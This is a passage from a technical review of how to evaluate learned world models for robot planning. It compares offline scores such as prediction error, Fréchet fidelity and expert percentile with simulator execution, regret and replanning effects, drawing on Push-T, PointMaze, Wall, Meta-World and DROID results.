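| DINO-WM | Adam | 0.0 | 2.8% | 21.5% |

Changing from CEM to Nevergrad lowered the Action Score with both models but raised all four success rates. With Adam, the Action Score fell to zero and success on Reach fell nearly to zero, but DINO-WM's success on Place hardly changed.

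These comparisons are indirect because the videos and the simulator show different scenes, and because the Action Score comes from a single plan of three actions, while in RoboCasa the planner can replan up to 12 times and correct its mistakes. The success rates for CEM and Nevergrad also have standard deviations of 7 to 17 percentage points, so the increases may be noise. The table shows that a drop of several points in the Action Score is weak evidence of a worse planner, but not that any particular distant plan worked.

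A stronger test would be to compute the distance and execute the plan in the same scene. Zhang and colleagues did this in two simulated tasks to find out what Fréchet fidelity can predict.

### Plans that are close to the recording and still fail

Zhang and colleagues tested nine groups of planner settings with the same trained model on Cube, where success depends on the grasp. They ran each group with three random seeds and 50 episodes per seed. Of these 1,350 episodes, none below a certain level of fidelity succeeded, and most above it also failed.

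On this task, some similarity to the expert's path was necessary for success but far from sufficient. An error of a few centimeters can make the gripper close beside the cube instead of on it. For example, if an expert's path reaches 30 centimeters from the start, a plan with 75% fidelity still deviates from it by as much as 7.5 centimeters.

Within one range of fidelity in the same data, a single-level planner and a multi-level planner scored equally offline but had opposite results at grasping, so the offline scores alone would not have distinguished them.

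The minimum fidelity may not apply to other tasks. Any successful path for moving a cube must take the gripper to the cube, as the expert's path does. A navigation task with several routes between start and goal has no such shared step, so a plan with very low fidelity could succeed.

The other task was closing a kitchen drawer in RoboCasa, where a partly closed drawer is a partial success. Zhang and colleagues tested 99 planner settings on 32 episodes each, again with one fixed model. Within a given planner setting, the drawer tended to close further in episodes with higher fidelity. The rank correlation was moderate and remained after they accounted for each episode's difficulty and how far the arm moved.

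They conclude from these two tests that a difference in fidelity on DROID is evidence that one planner is better than another, but not evidence of how much better. Even this conclusion goes somewhat beyond the drawer result, because the correlation they rely on compares episodes under the same planner settings, whereas on DROID they rank different planners and models. A correlation across planner settings would be more relevant, but they say that differences between the settings' averages inflate it. Both tests also used a single trained model, so neither shows that fidelity ranks different models correctly.

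Distance measures can also miss a failed grasp. Fréchet fidelity and the usual form of the Action Score leave out the gripper's closure, so a plan can match the expert's path perfectly with the gripper open. Terver and colleagues report a similar failure in a Meta-World bin-picking task. The decoded prediction showed the arm picking up an object, but when they executed half of the plan in the simulator, the arm moved to the target location without it.

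Their models also had little success at picking up objects in RoboCasa, because their predictions of the gripper's position were slightly off. In the Reach task, JEPA-WM always predicted the gripper too far to the left. Such an error barely changes a distance score, but it is enough to make the gripper miss a small object.

### The DROID clip with zero fidelity

Zhang and colleagues decoded the plans for all 16 of their DROID clips. The plans' fidelity ranged from zero to 75%. In the decoded images, the gripper moves down toward the object before heading for the goal, and they report that this happens even in the clip with zero fidelity. They interpret this to mean that the planned path didn't follow the expert's, but the planner still had some information about where the object was.

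In the example above, a plan that goes exactly to the object and then returns to the start also has zero fidelity, so a single number for the whole path can't show that the first half was right.

The images would also look like this if the planner had exploited the model. The fidelity comes from the actions, but the images come from the predicted latent states, so they could show a successful approach even if the actions would take the gripper somewhere else.

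Camera placement can cause such an error. DROID's camera positions vary between scenes, and the model receives only one view at a time, so it has to infer from the image which way a command will move the gripper. If it gets the direction wrong, the gripper can approach the object in the prediction but move past it in reality. JEPA-WM's consistent leftward shift in RoboCasa, which Terver and colleagues connect with camera and action calibration, may be a milder case.

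The planner kept every action within two standard deviations of the average in the training data, so it could not choose grossly oversized actions like those on Wall. This limit makes exploitation less likely here but does not rule it out, since a similar limit did not change Tian and colleagues' adversarial rate on Cube.

An evaluator can answer part of the question from the recording. The recorded actions show where the expert's gripper closed, and therefore roughly where the object was. The evaluator could add up the planned actions to get the planned path, then measure how close it comes to that point. If the path passes within a few centimeters, the planner did find the object, and the low fidelity comes from another part of the path. If the path never gets near, the decoded approach is wrong.

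The rest requires execution. Zhang and colleagues had no simulator for DROID that would run on their hardware, so someone would have to set up a similar scene with a real arm and run the 36 actions without replanning. There are at least three possible results:

- The gripper never gets near the object. The model's prediction was wrong from the approach onward.
- The gripper reaches the object but fails to grasp it or carries it to the wrong place. The planner knew where the object was, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but the plan is still adversarial if the model predicted success.
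- The object ends up at the goal. The plan is genuine and simply took a different path from the expert's.

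## Why offline scores do not show that a model is ready for control

A recording shows the result of one action sequence from each starting point, so offline evaluation can check the model's prediction only for that sequence. A planner chooses among thousands of sequences from the same point, so it needs accurate predictions for the others too.

### Where the errors count

A validation loss averages the model's error over the states and actions in the recordings, weighted by how often they occur (the data distribution). But the choice of plan depends on the model's error over the states and actions for which the planner runs the model during its search (the query distribution).

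Suppose a cart can move at most one unit per step, so a command to move three units moves it only one. In the recordings, 99% of the commands are for one unit or less and 1% are for three units. The model predicts that the cart always moves the commanded distance. Its predictions are exact for the small commands and off by two units for the large ones, so its mean squared error on the recordings is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04.

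If the goal is now three units away and the cart has a single step to reach it, CEM quickly concentrates on large commands. If 80% of the commands it tries are for three units, the model's mean squared error over those it tries is 0.8 × 2² = 3.2. CEM returns the command for three units, which the model predicts will take the cart exactly to the goal, but the cart stops two units short.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general relation between the two errors. With μ for the data distribution and ν for the query distribution,

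mean squared error over ν ≤ max(ν/μ) × mean squared error over μ

The ratio ν/μ compares how often the planner tries an action in a state with how often the recordings contain it. For the cart, the largest ratio is 0.8/0.01 = 80, and the error over the queries is exactly 80 times the error on the recordings. Recording ten times as many steps in the same way would leave the ratio at 80. If the recordings contained no large commands, the model's error on the recordings would be zero, the ratio would be infinite, and the formula would put no limit on the error over the queries.

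The same paper argues that a planner can find a bad plan that looks best only if the predictor is nonlinear. The cart is a counterexample. Its model is linear but still misleads the planner because the real cart is nonlinear.

### What recordings can show about actions

Covering the right actions is not always enough. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, distinguish between predicting what usually follows a history h and predicting what would follow if the agent took the actions a:

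P(o | h) and P(o | h, do(a))

Here o stands for the future observations. The "do" means that something outside the recording sets the actions, regardless of what the person who made the recording would have chosen. A planner needs the second prediction. Recordings can supply it only if they contain the relevant actions and nothing missing from the recorded history influences both the choice of action and its result.

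Suppose an operator pulls hard on a drawer only when it feels stuck, which the camera does not show. In the recordings, drawers barely move when the operator pulls hard, so a model trained on them may predict that pulling harder moves a drawer less. Held-out recordings from the same operator have the same pattern, so the model's error on them would still be low. The faulty position labels in the Wall data probably went unnoticed for a similar reason, since the held-out recordings came from the same release.

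Videos of people contain no record of robot actions, so another network has to infer them. Any error it makes becomes part of what the world model learns.

### Prediction error

You et al. tested whether validation loss predicts control performance on two simulated tasks, TwoRoom and Push-T. They trained twelve latent world models much like LeWM, with three random seeds for each combination of task and training loss. One loss scored single predicted steps, and the other scored several steps in a row. They then measured each model's loss on held-out expert trajectories and its success rate with a CEM planner.

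Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. The three Push-T models trained on single steps had losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, while their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Within one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest loss succeeded in 90% of episodes, while the checkpoint from one epoch earlier succeeded in 98%.

Another score, which compares predicted and real trajectories for actions the planner could choose, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with success. It isn't an offline score, because obtaining the real trajectories requires executing those actions.

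With only twelve models, a measured correlation of 0.024 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6, so it doesn't establish that the correlation is zero. The success rates are also noisy. They are all multiples of 2%, which would fit 50 episodes per model and give each rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The Push-T losses were so similar that they could hardly have predicted large differences in success, and a model with ten times the loss might well have planned worse. You and colleagues say that their comparison needs repeating with five seeds. The results suggest that validation loss is a poor way to choose among models that already predict well, but they don't show that it is useless for rejecting bad ones.

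A second experiment isolates the cause better because it uses artificial systems with known equations. Actions could move only half of these systems outside the region that the data covered.

| Actions can leave the region covered by data | Error within that region | Extra true cost of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| No | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Yes | 0.64 | 11.9 |

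Systems with nearly the same error on the data had very different results. Even the larger error added no cost when the planner stayed within the data, but when the planner could leave it, roughly tripling the error made the extra cost about 20 times as large. The paper's worst-case bound held throughout but was far too loose to predict these costs, allowing up to 20.5 where the measured cost was 0.61.

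Nathan Lambert and colleagues described this problem in 2020 and called it objective mismatch. In Yu and colleagues' summary of that work, researchers train a model to predict the next step but want it to produce good control, and success at one often correlates little with success at the other. A perfect model would do both, but a model of limited size must make some errors, and average prediction error gives no extra weight to the ones that matter for the task. An extreme case is the LeWM trained on DROID that kept the background and discarded the arm.

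A larger model does not necessarily solve this. Alrasheed and colleagues enlarged a predictor from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters. This improved its validation loss but did not enable the planner to rank actions reliably for more distant goals than before.

### Visual quality

*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 robot benchmarks. Of these, 43 score a world model's predictions or generated videos without executing any actions, and only four turn predictions into executed actions. The two benchmarks discussed next are among those four, and both also measure visual quality.

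*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests video models on four kinds of task. In the task with the most detailed results, an agent in a simulated building has to identify an object that is partly hidden or visible only from an awkward angle. One policy proposes several plans, the video model predicts what the agent would see under each, and another policy uses these predicted views to choose a plan. Without a video model, a vision-language model (a network that takes both images and text as input) succeeded in 50.3% of the task's 551 episodes.

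The table shows how often the agent succeeded with released video models, before and after further training on pairs of actions and observations.

| Video model | Parameters | Success as released | Success after training on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 1.5 billion | 57.7% | 61.0% |
| LTX-Video | 2 billion | 56.1% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 2 billion | 55.4% | 60.3% |
| Wan2.2 (small) | 5 billion | 55.4% | 56.3% |
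| Wan2.1 | 14 billion | 58.3% | 62.6% |
| Wan2.2 (large) | 14 billion active | 59.5% | 62.4% |

Every model helped, and each helped more after the extra training. After that training, the smallest model did better than the much larger models in their released form. Visual quality, which the benchmark measures with two networks trained to match human preferences, did not reliably predict success.

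A second score, controllability, did rise with success. It uses LPIPS, an image-difference measure, to measure how closely the predicted view matches the real view after the same actions. Evaluators could compute it from recorded actions and frames, so it's essentially a prediction error and an offline score. Visual quality's failure to track success is therefore no reason to reject every offline score. But controllability doesn't fully explain success, because the highest success rate, 64.8%, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial model that takes text instructions and had no extra training on actions.

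Gains were much smaller when a robot arm had to handle objects. Adding the best video model raised the vision-language model's success rate from 44.5% to 46.5%, a difference of four episodes in 200. *World-in-World* attributes the small gain to the difficulty of predicting contact and how objects move.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 models on videos of a two-armed robot. It combined 16 measures of video quality into one score, which had a correlation of 0.825 with human judgments but only 0.360 with success at planning. In the planning test, a world model generated a future from a first frame and an instruction, a second network recovered the robot's actions, and a simulator executed them.

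This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the planning test covered only six models and two tasks. With six models, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.9. The test also left out the two models with the best-looking videos, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6. TesserAct did worst on the first task, with 1% success, and best on the second, with 35%. The low success rates are clearer evidence. No world model exceeded 20% on the first task or 35% on the second, while a policy that chooses actions directly reached 77% and 66%.

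An overall quality score can hide large differences between a model's individual scores. Veo 3.1 scored 0.93 for following instructions and 0.79 for realistic interaction with objects, the highest of the 14 models on both. But it scored only 0.12 for how well the arm's path in the video matched the recorded path, compared with 0.48 for CtrlWorld, a model conditioned on actions. Veo received only text and a starting frame, so it may sometimes have shown a different path that would also work. Even so, a convincing video of a completed task is little help to a planner, which must predict where particular commands will move the arm.

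### Expert actions among random ones

A test closer to planning gives the model several action sequences and checks whether it ranks a good one above the others. Alrasheed and colleagues took moments from successful expert demonstrations on Meta-World's simulated robot-arm tasks. At each moment, they scored the expert's next actions and 100 random action sequences by how close the model predicted each would get to a later state in the demonstration. The expert percentile is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's actions, so 0 is perfect and 50 is no better than chance.

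When the model predicted twenty steps ahead to a target twenty steps away, this test was too easy to distinguish good models from worse ones. The next table compares it with a harder version, in which the alternatives are the expert's actions with moderate random changes. All the models use the same predictor design but different image encoders.

| Encoder | Percentile against random sequences | Percentile against altered expert actions |
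|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.00 | 13.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.00 | 20.7 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.02 | 28.9 |
| DINOv2 | 0.00 | 33.7 |
| VideoPrism | 0.34 | 35.4 |

Most random sequences don't move the arm toward anything useful, so even a rough model can reject them. Altered copies of the expert's sequence are more plausible, and smaller changes made them harder to distinguish from the original. In a separate test of V-JEPA 2.1 on four tasks, the expert's percentile rose from 2.5 with large changes to 25.0 with small ones. A copy that outranks the expert isn't always a model error, because a slightly altered copy may work as well or better.

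A planner's own candidates are an even harder test, because the search favors sequences that the model overrates. If CEM finds a region of sequences with lower predicted cost than the expert's, almost all its later candidates will outrank the expert. With the same model, the expert's percentile could then be near 0 against random sequences and near 100 against the planner's final candidates. Liu and colleagues found a similar contrast on AntMaze when they compared recorded actions with the results of gradient search.

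Rare errors also barely change the average. If a model badly overrates one random sequence in 1,000, that is enough to mislead a search through 9,000, but it adds only 0.1 to the expert percentile.

The expert percentile depends on how far ahead the planner predicts as well as on the model. In a drawer-closing task with a target twenty steps away, one model had an expert percentile of 74.6, worse than chance, when it predicted five steps ahead, and 0 when it predicted all twenty. Researchers therefore have to measure the percentile again whenever they change the planning setup.

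### Distance to a logged drive

In driving, a planned path can stay close to a recorded one at every step and still lead to failure. A log of a human driver contains camera images and the path the car took. An evaluator can give a planner each moment of the log and measure how far its planned path is from the driver's.

Suppose the planner steers two centimeters too far to the left at every step. An offline test starts each step from the human driver's recorded position, so the measured error never exceeds two centimeters. If the planner drives the car and doesn't correct the drift, the car is two meters off after 100 steps, which can put it in another lane. The images it then receives may look unlike anything in the log. Other drivers would also react to the car's new position, whereas those in the log keep following their recorded paths.

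A planner can achieve a low average distance from the recorded paths without responding to traffic. On a straight road, a planner that continues at the current speed will stay close to most recorded paths. It will miss the rare moment when the driver brakes for a pedestrian, but that moment has little effect on an average over hours of driving.

Benchmarks can avoid these problems by letting the system drive. Yu and colleagues describe WorldSimBench, a 2024 benchmark that runs its driving test in the CARLA simulator. The test scores the car on how much of the route it completes and which traffic rules it breaks, so taking a safe path that differs from a human driver's does not lower the score.

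### What offline scores are good for

Computing offline scores costs much less than running a robot and puts no hardware at risk. Offline tests are also easy to repeat, because two laboratories can run their models on exactly the same frames and actions, whereas two physical robots will differ in their cameras, wear and surroundings.

Offline scores are the only scores available for many datasets. BridgeData V2, for example, contains recordings of a real WidowX robot arm, without labels for success. Alrasheed and colleagues ran their ranking test on 2,958 of its episodes, without needing a robot, by comparing the recorded actions with random actions of the same typical size. The released V-JEPA 2-AC ranked the recorded actions higher when the target was one step ahead, but its rankings were close to chance for targets ten steps ahead. This is a reason not to use the model on this arm with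 distant goals, but it doesn't measure the model's general ability, because the model had learned from a different robot and predicted only five steps.

Offline scores can also help explain a success rate. Yu and colleagues point out that success depends on the planner, the reward model and the training data as well as the world model. A robot's success rate alone therefore doesn't identify which part caused a failure. An evaluator can use recordings to discover, for example, that a model makes the same prediction whatever the action, which makes it unsuitable for planning.

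A model with a bad offline score can still be good enough for control. Its average error may be high because it predicts shadows and backgrounds poorly, even though it predicts everything the planner needs well.

### When an offline score predicts control

Offline scores are most likely to predict control performance when the planner tries actions similar to those in the recordings. A planner that chooses among a few sensible proposals is less likely than one that searches freely to pick a strange action that the model overrates. This may be why simulating more futures helped in *World-in-World*, where a policy proposes the plans. Raising the number from 3 to 11 per episode increased one model's success at recognizing objects from 53.4% to 61.0%.

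Researchers have to execute plans to check whether a score works for a particular planner. Alrasheed and colleagues did this on eight tasks that their model had not trained on. They predicted at least 95% success if the model passed the expert-percentile test at any distance, and at most 30% if it never passed. This rule was right for seven of the eight.

That is a good result, but the tasks fell into two very different groups. The world-model planner succeeded in 98.8% of episodes on the four tasks that were close variants of training tasks, and in 10.0% on the four that had new objects or movements. Knowing which group a task belonged to would have predicted success about as well as the offline test did. Testing tasks of intermediate difficulty would show whether the offline test predicts anything beyond that grouping.

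Shang and colleagues tested a different use of world models, estimating how well existing policies perform. They ran five policies inside a world model, had a vision-language model judge whether each attempt succeeded, and compared the resulting success rates with those from a simulator. CtrlWorld's ranking of the policies closely matched the simulator's, while Cosmos-Predict 2.5's matched it less well. Both models consistently overestimated success rates, even though nobody had optimized the policies against them. Shang and colleagues suspect that the models had partly overfitted to recordings of successful attempts.

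A user of CtrlWorld could therefore trust its ranking of similar policies more than its estimate of any one policy's success. Even the ranking might fail for a policy trained inside the model, which could learn to exploit the model. Yu and colleagues surveyed roughly forty papers that use world models for planning, training or testing policies. About a dozen compared rankings of fixed policies in this way. Almost none reported the gap between predicted and real value for actions optimized against the model, though the survey relied on each paper's main measures and may have missed some in appendices. Tian and colleagues' comparison of predicted and true cost is a rare example of such a measurement.

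To calibrate an offline score for choosing world models, researchers need to test several models with the planner they intend to use. The tests of Fréchet fidelity used only one model. If the true correlation between a score and success is 0.6, a study needs about 20 models to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero. Researchers would have to repeat the calibration if they changed the planner or let it search longer, because either change alters the distribution of queries to the model. The most direct way to calibrate is to execute the planner's candidate plans from the same state and check whether the model ranks them correctly, which usually requires a simulator.

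## What execution in a simulator shows and what it can hide

Executing a plan in a simulator shows the outcome of the planner's chosen actions without relying on the world model. Researchers can also reset the simulator to the same starting state as often as needed, so they can execute the plans the planner rejected as well as the one it returned.

Most papers use the simulator only to measure the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal while replanning. But this rate can be high even if many of the agent's plans are adversarial.

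### Executing the candidates

Zhang and Li tested the released JEPA-WM and DINO-WM checkpoints by executing the candidates the planner had compared. They ran 144 episodes on each of four tasks: PointMaze, Push-T, Wall and a Meta-World task in which a robot arm reaches past a wall. At the first decision of each episode, they collected four sets of 64 action sequences. One set came from the first iteration of CEM, one from the last iteration, and one from recordings that started nearby. The fourth contained simple hand-built sequences, such as constant or random actions.

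They executed every sequence from the episode's starting state and computed its true cost J, which is below 1 if the sequence succeeds. The regret of the planner's choice is the difference between its true cost and the lowest true cost in the set. Dividing by the regret of a random choice gives the normalised regret:

NR = Σ_i [J_i(ĉ_i) − J_i*] / Σ_i [J̄_i − J_i*]

Here ĉ_i is the candidate with the lowest predicted cost in episode i, J_i* is the lowest true cost among that episode's candidates, and J̄_i is their average true cost. Normalised regret is 0 for a planner that always picks the candidate with the lowest true cost and 1 for a planner that picks at random.

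For example, suppose four candidates have true costs of 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 5.2, which average 2.0. If the planner picks the second, its regret is 0.4, compared with an average of 1.6 for a random choice, so the normalised regret is 0.25. The chosen plan succeeds because its cost is below the success threshold of 1. If all four costs were 10 higher, the regret would be the same but every candidate would fail.

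The table gives the normalised regret for JEPA-WM after a small search with 5 iterations of 64 candidates.

| Task | Recorded sequences | First CEM iteration | Last CEM iteration | Last iteration, scored on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Push-T | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Meta-World | 1.99 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

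The last column is a control in which Zhang and Li encoded the frame each candidate actually reached and computed the planner's cost from that frame instead of the predicted one. This removes the predictor's errors and leaves only those of the cost function.

On PointMaze, the control removes nearly all of the regret, so the planner chose badly because the model predicted the outcomes wrongly, as one would expect from exploitation. On Push-T, the control removes very little of the regret, so even a perfect predictor would not have helped much in choosing among these candidates. The distance between latent states misranks real outcomes there, which is closer to reward hacking.

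On Meta-World, none of the planner's candidates reached the goal, so the model had only failed plans to rank. At least one recorded sequence reached the goal in 26% of episodes, but the model never ranked a successful one first.

These figures apply only to the candidates and the true cost that Zhang and Li chose. In a separate Push-T test, they used 32 scripted pushes and measured how much of the target region the block covered. The same JEPA-WM checkpoint ranked a best candidate first in 2.4% of cases, while a random ranking would do so in 5.8%.

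### What a high success rate left out

Zhang and Li also report coverage, the share of episodes in which at least one candidate plan succeeds, because regret does not show whether a set contains any plan that works. They ran JEPA-WM with the small search and with the released one (30 iterations of 300 candidates), either executing a single plan or replanning after every block of five actions. After each single-plan search, they also executed the candidates from the last iteration.

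| Task | Search | One plan | With replanning | Coverage | Top-scored candidate | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Small | 61.8% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze | Released | 77.1% | 91.0% | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T | Small | 12.5% | 36.1% | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
| Push-T | Released | 67.4% | 68.1% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Wall | Small | 27.1% | 54.9% | 36.1% | 29.9% | 3.9% |
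| Wall | Released | 73.6% | 87.5% | 84.0% | 74.3% | 71.7% |

With replanning, both searches succeed in about 90% of PointMaze episodes. But after the small search, the top-scored candidate fails in more than a third of the episodes where at least one candidate works. After the released search, the top-scored candidate does no better than one picked at random.

In 82 of the 144 PointMaze episodes, some final candidates succeeded and others failed. In those episodes, the top-scored candidate succeeded 72% of the time and a randomly chosen one 74%.

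On PointMaze, the predicted cost is useful for finding a good region of plans, but not for picking the best plan within it. A random final candidate succeeds in 34% of episodes after the small search and 77% after the released one, and only the predicted cost guided the search toward the better candidates.

The importance of replanning varies by task. On Push-T, it added less than one percentage point after the released search. Zhang and Li also compared the two methods there with the same total number of scored sequences. Using them all on one plan solved 70 of 144 problems, while dividing them among several plans solved 52.

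### How replanning hides a wrong model

An agent can succeed even when its model is badly wrong. Suppose the agent has to travel 50 units in a straight line and stop within 4.5 units of the goal, but its model predicts half the distance that each action really moves it. The planner returns five equal blocks of actions, each predicted to cover 10 units.

If the agent executes the whole plan, it travels 100 units and ends 50 units past the goal. If it executes only the first block, it travels 20 units, takes a new picture and plans again for the remaining 30. Repeating this after every block leaves it 18, 10.8, 6.5 and then 3.9 units from the goal, so it succeeds. All five plans are adversarial, because each would miss the goal if executed in full.

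Tian and colleagues measured a large difference of this kind on Wall, where the DINO-WM model underestimates movement by half. CEM's plan solved 39% of the problems without replanning, while the released procedure, which replans, solved 88%. Replanning accounts for only part of that difference, because the released procedure also stops each search after 10 iterations instead of 30, before the plans deteriorate. Its first plan alone solved 54% of the problems, and replanning once raised that to 88%.

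If the problems solved by the first plan stayed solved, the second plan solved about 74% of the remaining problems. Its task may have been easier, since a failed first plan can still take the agent through the door.

An agent that will always replan should be tested with replanning, but the resulting success rate holds only for conditions in which the agent can correct its mistakes. The success rate may fall if the agent replans less often or if a mistake can't be undone, for example when the first few actions knock an object off a table.

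### Missed solutions and misjudged plans

When an executed plan fails, the search may have missed a good plan, or the model may have predicted a lower cost for a bad plan than for a good one. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate these cases using problems with a known solution. They compare the solution's predicted cost with those of CEM's candidates. If the solution has the lowest predicted cost, the planner would have chosen it had it been among the candidates, so they call the failure a search failure. Otherwise they call it a scoring failure.

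The first test of DINO-WM used 64 Push-T problems from its training data and executed 900 of CEM's 9,000 candidate plans for each problem. The candidate with the lowest predicted cost solved 44 problems, and only 47 problems had any successful candidate among the 900. In 17 of the 20 failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 candidates, so these were counted as search failures. Most failures on unseen Push-T problems were also search failures, including 29 of 34 for DINO-WM and 23 of 28 for JEPA-WM.

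On Meta-World, by contrast, the known solution never had a lower predicted cost than CEM's candidates. Jia and colleagues found that the cost separated successful plans from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.94 when computed from the frames that the simulator reached, but 0.54, close to chance, when computed from the model's predictions. The fault therefore lay in the predictions rather than the cost function, as in model exploitation. Zhang and Li's control helped much less on Meta-World, but all their planner's candidates had failed, so the task was to rank failures rather than to tell success from failure.

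The distinction also predicts when more searching will help. A search four times as large lowered the cost of the real outcome only where most failures were search failures, and the reduction was clear only for DINO-WM.

Whether a planner fails by search or by scoring can change within the same task. When the goal was twice as far away, half of DINO-WM's failures on Push-T became scoring failures. A search failure doesn't rule out exploitation. On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures, although Tian and colleagues found many adversarial plans there. This can happen because a bad plan can have a lower predicted cost than every working plan the search tried, but a higher predicted cost than a working plan it never tried.

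### Rank correlation during the search

Regret depends only on the planner's first choice, but CEM uses the ranking of many candidates to direct its next round of search. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, measure how well the predicted ranking matches the true one. For each of 30 pairs of start and goal, they draw 64 random action sequences, execute them all and compute the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and true costs. The average over the 30 pairs is the Plan-Real Spearman. Their CEM-stage Spearman repeats the measurement on candidates from the beginning, middle and end of a CEM search.

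On Push-T, LeWM's correlation was 0.40 among CEM's first candidates, 0.23 after 15 iterations and 0.04 among the final elites. Three variants with extra training losses started higher, at about 0.52 to 0.54, but also ended near zero. Measuring the correlation on random plans would therefore have greatly overstated how well any of these models ranks the plans that CEM compares at the end of its search.

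Wang, Zuo and colleagues explain why the final candidates are hard to rank. Let c be a plan's true physical distance from the goal, and ĉ its predicted distance in latent space. If the predicted final latent state is off by at most ε, then

μc − ε ≤ ĉ ≤ Lc + ε

where μ and L are the smallest and largest factors by which the encoder scales a physical distance. The model is sure to rank a better plan above a worse one only if

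μ · c_worse > L · c_better + 2ε

With a perfect encoder (μ = L = 1), the plans' true distances must differ by more than 2ε. CEM's later candidates end at increasingly similar distances, so fewer pairs meet this condition even if the model's errors don't grow. A correlation near zero among the elites may therefore mean that the remaining plans are about equally good, which is harmless, but the low correlation is a problem when some of those plans succeed and others fail, as in those 82 PointMaze episodes.

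The measure fails when the true costs are tied. On Cube, Wang, Zuo and colleagues could not compute a reliable correlation because most random action sequences never touch the cube and so leave it in the same place.

### Better ranking with lower success

A model that ranks executed candidates better does not always plan better. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of LeWM on a benchmark where the agent pushes small objects around. Both were trained with an extra loss that rewards latent states from which a network can recover the action. One version applied this loss only to the encoder's output, while the other also applied it to the predictor's output.

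The encoder-only version had a higher rank correlation (0.88 compared with 0.84) but succeeded in only 29.0% of 400 trials, compared with 36.8% for the other version. Strohm and colleagues suggest that the second loss may make predictions more useful to CEM over a whole episode, but they say their data do not establish this.

The correlations also came from CEM's first candidates on the easiest level, where the agent only has to move to a zone. The success rates, however, covered four levels, three of which require pushing, and depended on CEM's later iterations as well. The comparison used only one training run per version.

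Zhang and Li trained two new scoring functions, one for PointMaze and one for Push-T. Both ranked fixed sets of candidates better than the planner's usual cost function, but neither raised the success rate. A new scoring function also changes which candidates the search generates, and it may score those inaccurately.

Two of the models that Wang, Zuo and colleagues trained had almost the same Plan-Real Spearman correlation on Push-T, 0.420 and 0.412, but the first succeeded in 64.0% of episodes and the second in 92.7%. A rank correlation can help explain a success rate, but the success rate still has to be measured.

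### The effect of changing an action

A model can predict the next state fairly accurately and still be wrong about the effect of the agent's action, because much of the next state would be the same under any action. A running robot, for example, keeps moving forward for a moment whatever its motors do. To choose between actions, a planner needs accurate predictions of how their outcomes differ.

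Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests this with matched interventions. From the same starting state, the same changes to the actions go into both the simulator and the model, and Vakalis compares their effects. The test has three stages, and a model must pass the first two before the third means anything:

1. A simple readout must be able to recover the relevant quantity, such as the robot's speed, from the encoding of the current state.
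2. The same readout must be able to detect the real effect of the change in the simulator's final state.
3. The effect in the model's prediction is then compared with the real effect, and with a prediction of no effect at all.

Without the first two stages, a bad result might just reflect a poor readout. Vakalis applied the test to three LeWM checkpoints for Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing its motor commands and looking at the effects five steps ahead. All three passed the first two stages, but their predictions of how the changes affected the robot's speed were worse than predicting no effect, with R² between −6.33 and −3.36 (1 would be perfect).

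This might not have shown up in an ordinary measure of prediction error, because the action changed the predicted latent state in nearly the same direction as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the predicted change that the speed readout used was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

The margin at the second stage was small. Even from the simulator's real final states, the readout had an R² of only 0.13 to 0.20 for the effect on speed, which left little signal for comparison. The severe failure also didn't appear in every test. Five predictors of another type, PreJEPA, had an R² close to zero on Cheetah. On a task where a simulated finger spins an object, one of three LeWM checkpoints did worse than predicting no effect, and the other two did better.

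Vakalis did not run a planner on these models and makes no claim about their success rates. The test can reveal a wrong prediction that a planner might exploit, but only executing plans can show whether a planner does exploit it.

### Scoring the actions that the agent executes

Replanning creates another mismatch. A planner may search over H steps and judge each plan by where it ends, but the agent executes only the first K steps before planning again. In a 2026 workshop paper, *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang point out that the planner is then scoring an endpoint that the agent never reaches by following that plan.

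Replanning during execution can make a usable model look bad. If a plan is scored only on where it ends, waiting first and moving later scores as well as moving right away. The agent may carry out the waiting part, plan again and wait again. It may then never reach the goal, even if every plan would have worked when carried out in full.

Vesessook and Yang repaired planning on Push-T and TwoRoom by scoring plans at the end of the executed part. Adding up costs along the way helped on a broader set of tasks. Neither method was enough on a harder version of TwoRoom, where the agent must move away from the goal to reach a distant door. The best planner with a single latent cost succeeded in 26.5% of episodes there, while planners that chose intermediate waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%.

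Executing the full plan shows whether the model predicted step H correctly. To measure exploitation in an agent that replans after K steps, an evaluator should also compare the predicted and real states at step K, because an error that appears only later may never affect what the agent does.

### Learned video models as test environments

The simulators discussed so far compute each outcome from programmed rules of motion and contact. Some researchers instead use a learned video model as the test environment. The policy chooses an action based on the generated images, and the model then generates the next images, so the test needs no robot or conventional simulator. In *World-in-World*, by contrast, the video model only helped the agent choose its actions, and a simulator determined what happened.

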